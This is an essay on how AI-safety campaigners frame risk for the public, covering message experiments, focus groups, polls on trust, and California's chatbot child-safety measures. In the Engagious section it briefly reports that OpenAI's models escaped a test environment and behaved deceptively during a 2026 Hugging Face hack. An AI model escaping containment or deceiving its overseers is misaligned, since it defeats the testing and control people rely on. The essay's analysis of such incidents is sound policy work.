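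An experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia fits this explanation. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave each participant a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. All raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was the only one set in the future. Campaigners may therefore be able to make a future danger vivid, but it is hard to convey extinction through one person's story.

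People who do believe the warning may not see anything they can do about it. Residents who dislike a data center can go to a planning meeting, but town councils don't hold hearings on superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate change and AI are both "too terrifying to contemplate". But the climate movement has given its supporters many ways to act, such as joining local campaigns and electing green candidates.

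Blunt warnings could also damage campaigners' credibility. One reader of MIRI's strategy feared that companies would soon appear to make progress in controlling AI, whether or not the progress was real. The public might then stop listening to people who had called the problem nearly hopeless, even when they warned about other dangers.

### What happens when people hear the warning

Most experiments on extinction messages date from 2023 and 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so their baseline figures are out of date, but the experiments still offer some evidence of how people react.

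In 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, tested news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched something about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. On average, 40% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it for the first time.

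The study had no comparison group that saw something unrelated. People who answer the same question twice, with an alarming video in between, can guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. The participants also came from Prolific, an online panel whose members tend to be more liberal and educated than the public.

The research group AI Impacts found much smaller effects when it tested short written arguments on about 570 Americans. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

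One of the eleven "arguments" was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did little to raise estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling, so their ratings are a poor guide to which arguments raise estimates. The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising estimates. It mentioned a 5% chance of extinction as an example. Participants' own average was 24%, so some may have lowered their estimates toward the experts' figure.

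In a first round with 40 people, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first round was too small to measure the effect precisely, but the result should concern campaigners, because people outside an experiment will also hear objections.

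A speaker who can answer objections may do better. Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book at Harvard University in March 2026. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered both before and after the event.

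The average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies proceeded largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The share strongly agreeing with the Center for AI Safety's statement rose from 73% to 85%.

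This audience was far from typical. Its median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey, though that survey question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, and like the Existential Risk Observatory, Kestin and Soares had no comparison group. Soares, who spoke at the event, also co-wrote the study. The event is better evidence that a long conversation can persuade interested newcomers than that the same message would persuade people who would never attend.

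These three studies mostly measured beliefs about danger. An Oxford master's student, who posted the results online as Johanna, also measured support for action. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk. One article focused on the danger, one described promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article did the most to make AI seem dangerous. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also raised support for a six-month pause the most. But all three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to rule out chance. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article. Johanna attributed this partly to readers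 finding it more credible and being more confident that regulation would work.

This is the most useful of the experiments for judging support for safety measures because it had a randomly assigned control group and asked about policies. It suggests that a campaign for a pause needs to evoke fear, while a campaign for an ordinary regulator can do as well by explaining how regulation would help. It used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Johanna also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

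Most participants in the experiments kept or raised their estimates, which gives little support to the idea that people automatically shut out talk of extinction. But researchers paid many of them to read the material, which they could have skipped at home. The studies also measured opinions immediately, so they don't show how much of the effect lasted. They don't show that extinction is a better subject than others either. It came last when Trippenbach and colleagues tested it against themes such as jobs and children.

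### Does talk of extinction distract from other harms?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from AI's more immediate risks. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI already posed risks. A House of Lords committee later said that fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

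Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from critics' articles and interviews. It starts from the premise that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion toward future risks.
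- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI is causing now. Together, the two premises imply that talk of extinction does distract from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues reject most of this. Investment in generative AI surged, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. Telling the public that its product might kill everyone would also be a strange way for a company to avoid regulation. As for politicians, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, which was about catastrophes. The second premise is also doubtful, because concern about one danger can draw attention to others.

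They concede that some distraction is possible, since different risks can need different remedies. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to stop an AI system from escaping control. Some of their replies are also weaker than they look. Newsom's decisions show only what one governor did in one year, and a company could talk about distant dangers to look responsible while fighting rules that would affect it now. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

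The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Two took place in the United States, and one was split between the United States and the United Kingdom. Three groups each read five headlines with short summaries, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

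Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third and largest experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

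One result did suggest that existential warnings distract from immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect did not recur in the third experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Participants also read only five headlines, which is little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

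People giving these ratings can mark every worry as serious, but funders and legislators have to choose between them. A foundation can't spend the same money on both loss of control over AI and biased hiring software, and a committee has a limited number of days for hearings. The experiments involved members of the public, so they can't show whether warnings of extinction have shifted funding or lawmakers' attention.

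The limited evidence suggests that warnings of human extinction have not drawn much money or lawmaking away from AI's present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics groups and President Biden's executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. But nobody knows how much more money or lawmaking would have gone to present harms without the warnings.

According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, some safety campaigners have had the opposite fear, that a focus on everyday concerns would draw attention away from existential risk and might even push it out of legislation. But total attention to AI, which both camps treated as fixed, grew in 2026, when the share of Americans who wanted the president and Congress to focus on AI tripled in ten months.

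### Parliamentarians and crowds

Campaigners have had more visible success with extinction warnings in private meetings than at protests. A team of three from the campaign group ControlAI took the warning to British parliamentarians and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI, the largest international group campaigning on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026.

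A parliamentarian is better placed than an ordinary listener to respond to the warning. She can ask questions and get answers, as the Harvard audience could but AI Impacts' participants couldn't. Preparing for unlikely disasters is part of her job. She can also act on the danger as soon as the meeting ends, even if only by signing a statement.

ControlAI's results show that talk of extinction doesn't stop politicians from supporting regulation in public. They don't show that it works better than a milder warning, because no other team held the same meetings with a different message. The parliamentarians who agreed to meet may have been worried already. They supported binding rules, which is far less than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

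Some advocates would rather keep the argument among officials and experts. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer quoted by Transformer, expects simplistic ideas to capture a mass movement and thinks its hardliners would embarrass more moderate groups. Extremism is a real danger because someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may feel entitled to do almost anything to stop it. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist. PauseAI and Stop AI, the group the activist had reportedly belonged to, both condemned violence.

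MIRI tries to reach both officials and the public, because elected politicians want to please their constituents. Support among parliamentarians may not be enough. In Britain, the government's promised AI bill had stalled by mid-2026 despite the hundred signatures from parliamentarians.

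## Campaigns about jobs, children and actual incidents

Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction now prefer to talk to the public about lost jobs and harm to children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that for a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The newer strategy targets voters and starts with their existing worries.

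### Why start with near-term harms

Trippenbach and colleagues begin their argument with two findings from psychology. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, and they remember information better when it relates to themselves. Most parents can imagine their own teenager confiding in a chatbot, but few can imagine a machine taking over the world.

Parents, office workers and people with mental health problems may complain about AI for different reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a legislator who hears from all of them has good reason to act, and that the law she writes may cover more than any one group asked for. They call this pressure "policy demand". If they are right, a rise in AI's salience can help to produce safety rules even when fear of catastrophe plays no part.

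Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. But 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. People with lower incomes were more concerned, and Trippenbach and colleagues think many of them see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them.

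### The Seismic message test

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, tested this strategy on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. It wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

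This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to everything, but MaxDiff forces them to choose. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people called it the most compelling, subtract the number of times they called it the least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people see the same four messages:

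| Message (invented example) | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

A message scores 1 if everyone found it the most compelling, −1 if everyone found it the least compelling, and 0 if people chose it as best and worst equally often. In Seismic's test, each message appeared about 3,500 times alongside a changing set of other messages, so no message could score well just because it was compared with weak ones.

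Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children did about equally well, which suggests the exact wording mattered little for that theme. For jobs and children, plain statements of a risk worked better than appeals to consensus or short stories.

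The ranking varied somewhat with age and politics. People 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, even though their own children were adults. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while those aged 25 to 34 responded most to messages about inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues' summary overstates how poorly messages about existential risk did by calling it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In their detailed results, it ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

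Seismic also used its five-country survey to look for people who were both worried about AI and likely to take civic action, and it highlights two groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and are twice as likely as other people to think it could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians" are older and better off, feel safer in their jobs, and worry about what AI will do to future generations. A campaign about jobs should suit the first group better than the second.

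### What the ranking leaves out

MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. Someone who finds every message compelling still has to choose one as the least compelling. In the example above, extinction would score −0.40 whether people found all four messages moving or boring. The ranking therefore doesn't show that existential risk, which came last, puts people off, or that anyone would sign a petition about jobs, which came first.

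Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score too.

Seismic asked people what would move them to act but didn't measure whether they acted, and AI Impacts found that people are not always good judges of what persuades them. Seismic's focus groups also give a reason to doubt the result for jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work but rarely saw the threat to it as a political issue, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

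Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal, set out plans for message experiments in Britain and the United States. In March 2026 the group published a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, which measured how willing they were to act after reading about a harm from AI. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

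Extinction was the weakest theme in both studies, which makes that result more believable than if it came from Seismic's test alone. Seismic is an advocacy group that wrote the messages and ran the test to support an argument it was already making. Jobs came first in Seismic's test but well behind the environment in the other study. Seismic didn't test the environment as a theme, and British and American workers may differ, so neither study establishes which near-term harm is best to lead with.

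Campaigners could learn more by watching what people do. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers working with the protest group Extinction Rebellion showed different advertisements for local climate events to more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The experiment compared an urgent instruction to attend and a polite invitation. An AI campaign could similarly test a message about jobs against one about extinction by counting the letters each produced.

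### When a real case replaced the warnings

The research firm Engagious tested a script that combined near-term harms with catastrophic ones. It ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July 2026 and again in August. Participants turned a dial to show which lines they liked as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports the results.

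The script began with problems people already knew, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved on to the risk of catastrophe and ended with six rules:

- The Energy Department would test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
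- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

In the first round, participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This result and Quinnipiac's figures suggest that a campaign for testing may not need to convince anyone that AI could end the world.

Engagious still wanted participants to take catastrophe seriously. Its first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

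Engagious then replaced the executives with an actual event, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and behaved deceptively. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering. Participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because Engagious admitted in the new script that the danger sounded like science fiction.

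The focus groups can't show how large the effect was. Focus groups are small, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or name a sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, which may explain some of the improvement. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which did much better.

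Engagious also tested a "techno-optimist" script arguing against safety rules, and it did badly. Participants doubted its promises of longer lives, more food and a booming economy. They did not believe AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious was looking for the best case for guardrails, and a technology company with a large advertising budget might write a better case against them.

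Some doubts remained after the stronger script. Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and some of the men worried that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, though most of those men favored a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

A real incident makes it much harder to argue that AI systems only do what their makers intend, but it doesn't prove that AI could wipe out humanity. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's negligence. He considers it a good example of the harm people should fear in the near future, which he expects to be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". By contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that after the incident more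 than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

Newport and the employees draw different lessons about the future, but a requirement to test and contain AI systems would make sense to both. An incident may therefore strengthen the case for rules more than the case that AI threatens human survival.

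Basing a campaign on incidents has drawbacks. Campaigners can't choose when incidents happen, and the focus groups show that many people miss even a major one. There is also little sign that this incident made the country as a whole more worried, since expectations of harm stayed about the same in Quinnipiac's polls. AI did become a higher priority for Americans that fall, but the election campaign and the fights over data centers could explain that just as well.

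### When details make a danger less believable

Vivid details can make people take a danger more seriously, but they also give people something specific to doubt. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The As-If Machine*, using stories with the participant as the main character. An AI system asked participants about their lives and wrote the opening of a story in which a policy failure affected them. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases.

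The researchers ran two experiments, neither of them about AI risk. The first, with 1,007 people, used a scenario in which cuts to science funding led to a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. The second, with 894 people, used one in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupted everyday life. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read an expert's story on the same subject, and others to use the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Afterward, everyone answered questions about how close the issue felt to their own lives and what they thought of the policy.

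The table shows how much higher people who wrote personalized stories scored than each comparison group. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A gain of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 36th from the top.

| Subject | Comparison group | Felt closer | Supported the policy more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
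| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
| Satellite security | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel much closer, but they changed opinions substantially only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the subject. If the same holds for AI, personal stories should change opinions more on unfamiliar measures, such as audits, than on whether AI will take people's jobs.

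Many participants said that a precise detail, the 14-month wait, helped them imagine the consequences of the cuts, but many others complained that it was unrealistic. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Opinions still changed more in that experiment, so a message can still persuade people when some find it implausible. Accounts of real events have the advantage that doubtful listeners can look them up.

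The personal story also led some participants to think about their own missed appointment instead of how the government funds science. In Seismic's focus groups, people facing the loss of a job similarly thought about retraining rather than a law. A mother who hears about a child harmed by a chatbot may just take away her son's phone. To win her support for a rule, a campaign also has to explain what the company failed to do and how the rule would have made a difference.

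### Is it manipulation to choose themes by testing them?

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, objects to this approach in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them, but he criticizes organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He expects such messages to produce bad laws, and draws a comparison with nuclear power. He says that oil companies encouraged fear of it, and that this fear held back nuclear energy and led to millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other fuels.

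Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. A health department may test several warnings about smoking and use the one people remember. The AI industry does similar research, and OpenAI paid for a survey on how data centers had affected the midterms. It is fairer to judge a campaign by whether its claims are true and proportionate, and whether the rule it calls for would reduce the harm it describes.

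Some of the advice from Trippenbach and colleagues fails that standard. They explain that news of a teenager's suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They also recommend vivid stories of present harm to raise AI's salience "regardless of how common they may be". This relies on a known error in people's judgment, which is close to what Ng accuses campaigners of doing. A campaign could tell the same story and add an estimate of how many users are at risk.

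Ng's comparison with nuclear power has a weakness too, because it assumes that fears about AI are as exaggerated as he thinks fears about nuclear power were, which the two sides dispute. His more specific claims are stronger, such as his claim that companies that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. A campaign that blamed AI for those layoffs would be misleading people, even if its leaders sincerely wanted safer AI.

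Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use a system like theirs, which writes personalized stories, to make an invented danger feel personal. Nobody else sees a story written for one person, so its reader can't compare it with what other people saw, as they could with a public advertisement.

### Would the public demand the wrong rules?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that many policies would satisfy public demand for AI regulation without making advanced AI any safer. People angry about electricity bills, for example, may stop campaigning once those bills are capped. He also thinks a mass movement would be bad at changing its demands. Useful safety rules have to change as companies change how they build AI, but supporters who joined to fight for one demand may see a new one as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can cite the number of deaths to justify switching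 from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no such number for the risk of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues accept part of this. They warn that a campaign about current harms could stall at shallow measures, such as parental controls, which calm the public without addressing the larger danger. But they think some rules would help against both kinds of harm. Outrage over chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits and liability. A regulator that had learned to audit chatbots for one danger could later audit more powerful systems for others. As an illustration rather than a forecast, they cite the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a single environmental movement.

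British law gives both sides some support, because rules prompted by one kind of harm have spread to similar harms but not yet to catastrophic ones. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful material Instagram had shown her. The Online Safety Act that followed went far beyond her case, and the government later extended it to AI chatbots. But the government's separate AI bill stalled despite broad public concern about children online.

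How far a rule reaches beyond the harm that prompted it probably depends on what that harm was. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, reports an online experiment in which negative messages about AI's energy use raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. A law prompted by that concern could limit data centers' electricity use without requiring anyone to test a model. Job loss could lead to retraining programs or higher unemployment benefits, which also have little to do with testing. A cyberattack by an AI system that its developer failed to contain would be a much more direct reason to require testing, incident reporting and a means of shutting the system down.

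The objection is therefore strong against campaigns that raise alarm about jobs or electricity and leave legislators to choose the remedy, but weaker against those that propose a specific rule, as Engagious did. Leicht himself favors small organizations that each work on a narrow issue. He cites Encode, a youth group that made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

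Leaving the public out also has risks. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress is bound to deal with AI, and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape the result. If safety campaigners stay away, people will still turn up because of data centers, but no one will ask them to support testing as well.

### Hiding the main worry

A group that campaigns on children's safety while its leaders mainly fear human extinction could lose people's trust when they find out about this motive. Parents might feel that the group had used their children. Its opponents could tell legislators that the parents who wrote to them had been recruited for another purpose, even if the parents meant what they wrote.

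Leicht thinks this could damage support that already exists. In his view, the Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws partly because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. If safety groups had organized that opposition, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as manufactured. He reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety groups get their money and discount advice from groups with certain donors.

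ControlAI's campaign among British parliamentarians suggests that a group can be open about extinction without losing influence. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 signatures in sixteen months. Gabriel Alfour, in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that experts advised the campaign to stick to "current issues" because politicians would not listen to talk of superintelligence. But ControlAI made its case to politicians in private, and the message tests suggest that talking only about extinction would win over fewer members of the public.

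Campaigners can start with jobs or children and still be open about their other fears. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, told Transformer that extinction is his main concern and that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Saying this publicly removes most of the deception, though a parent who sees only an advertisement about chatbots still wouldn't know about the larger concern. In its script, Engagious told listeners about catastrophic risk before asking them to support any rule, and they supported the rules anyway.

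Groups with different fears can also work together openly. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes the London march of February 2026, which PauseAI organized with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI is already causing. The two groups turned out in equal numbers. Neither had to adopt the other's main worry, and marchers could see what each group stood for.

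## Who is speaking, and whom the public trusts

People can react differently to the same proposal depending on who makes it. Suppose a speaker at a town meeting says AI companies should have to pass an outside safety test. If she runs an AI company, listeners may assume she knows the subject but wonder what she stands to gain. If her son died after confiding in a chatbot, few will question her motives, though some may doubt she knows how to test a model. If she is a Democratic senator, some Republicans in the room will dismiss the proposal.

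Some listeners judge a speaker's expertise and motives, and whether she belongs to their group. This is often sensible, because few people can check for themselves whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But it can mislead them, since a company with something to gain may still be telling the truth.

### Distrust of companies and of enforcers

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and 29% answered "not so much". Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

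People also doubt the rules that companies propose for themselves. In June, 43% told Verasight that these proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% thought the companies had both aims equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. The answer options included motives, such as "genuinely trying to prevent harm", that some respondents may not have considered before. Even so, nearly two-thirds of those with a view said the proposals were mainly for the companies' benefit.

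Distrust of companies is a good reason to want rules, but people may also distrust whoever enforces them. In October, Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency got 33%, AI companies and an international organization got 21% each, and 17% of respondents trusted none of the options.

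Two-thirds of the same respondents wanted more regulation, so at least half of those who wanted it did not pick a new federal agency. They might still accept one, even though it was not in their top three. In Verasight's poll, 49% wanted the government to have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% wanted the company to have it.

A voter who distrusts both OpenAI and Washington can support "independent safety standards" if she imagines an enforcer she trusts. When a bill assigns enforcement to the Commerce Department, she has to think about the people who run it, and she may turn against the bill even though she is just as worried about AI. It is unclear how many voters would do this.

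Giving the work to outside experts would suit public opinion better but wouldn't remove the problem. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to keep that company happy. If the government decides who may audit, voters have to trust the government again.

### When the people building AI give the warning

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, and their companies have kept building AI. Some people think the executives probably mean what they say, because executives rarely say damaging things about their own products. Others see the warning as marketing, because it implies that the technology is powerful and therefore worth buying or investing in. Still others suspect that the companies want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

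This last suspicion is about regulatory capture, which happens when rules or regulators that are supposed to restrain an industry serve it instead of the public. A company can capture a rule by helping to write it. It can also capture a regulator gradually, for example by supplying most of the regulator's information or hiring its staff.

Some people who work on AI safety understand why outsiders are suspicious. Transformer quotes the researcher Daniel Filan, who said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust the movement's stated motives when acting on them leads to the same results as seeking power.

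The forum post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argues that the two executives make other people's warnings less believable. On this view, the public hears about extinction mostly from executives who never say "shut it down", concludes they are lying to create hype, and then distrusts anyone who says something similar. This could help explain why executives' warnings failed with conservatives in the Engagious focus groups. But the post offers no data, and readers disputed parts of it. One pointed out that people can reject a moratorium on data centers without cheering for the leading companies.

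A company's behavior is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. The table shows what each reading would predict.

| Evidence | Sincere fear | Marketing | Locking out rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a specific bill | Supports rules that bind the company itself | Prefers voluntary promises | Supports rules that small companies can't afford to follow |
| Conduct where no law applies | Delays or limits its own products at a cost | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
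| Private messages | As worried as in public | Less worried than in public | Interested in the effect on competitors |

The public evidence on whether AI companies' warnings are sincere is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which exempted nearly all startups. That counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted rules to burden small rivals, but it also makes its warnings look less sincere. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, the company later backed a state bill limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm. That support is easier to explain by self-interest than by fear. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted its Claude Mythos model to a vetted group in April 2026, but the decision also advertised how capable the model was.

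An executive can have several motives at once, and none of them determines whether the danger is real. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher who helped develop modern AI but doesn't run an AI company, gives a similar warning.

Suspicion of AI companies doesn't necessarily reduce support for safety rules. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is a sales pitch may still want an outsider to check the product. Suspicion is more likely to reduce support for a bill that an AI company has endorsed.

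### The California child safety initiative

OpenAI and one of its critics, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, proposed a rule together on children's use of chatbots in California after taking opposite sides on an earlier bill. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored that bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. The group blamed the industry in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom signed a milder law, SB 243, the same month as the veto. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship, to have a plan for responding to suicidal users.

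Common Sense Media then proposed a strict ballot measure, and in December OpenAI filed a rival one. CalMatters reports that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law. The measure with more votes would have canceled the other, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Many voters might have voted for both, so the milder measure could have canceled the stricter one. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, complained that OpenAI had reused the bill's language and that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to add further protections.

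On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. The table compares the proposals with the law California eventually passed. Its sources are the California Secretary of State, Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, Forlini's *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (2026), and Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

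| Proposal | Main contents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media's initiative | Risk labels; no "unacceptable risk" chatbots for children; new penalties in lawsuits over harm; no smartphones in schools | Failed July 7, 2026 |
| OpenAI's initiative | Telling minors that a chatbot is AI; a plan for preventing suicide and self-harm content; annual reports to the state | Replaced by the merged version |
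| Merged initiative | Age estimates; parental controls; annual independent audits; no ads aimed at minors; enforcement by the attorney general | Failed August 21, 2026 |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Age checks; parental controls; time limits for minors; crisis support; incident reports; liability for failing to take reasonable precautions | Signed September 10, 2026 |

OpenAI was open about what it gained from the reputation of its partner, Common Sense Media. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that the group had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was "incredibly important for the societal license to be able to operate". Jim Steyer, who runs the group, said he would use whatever combination of strategies got protections for children into law.

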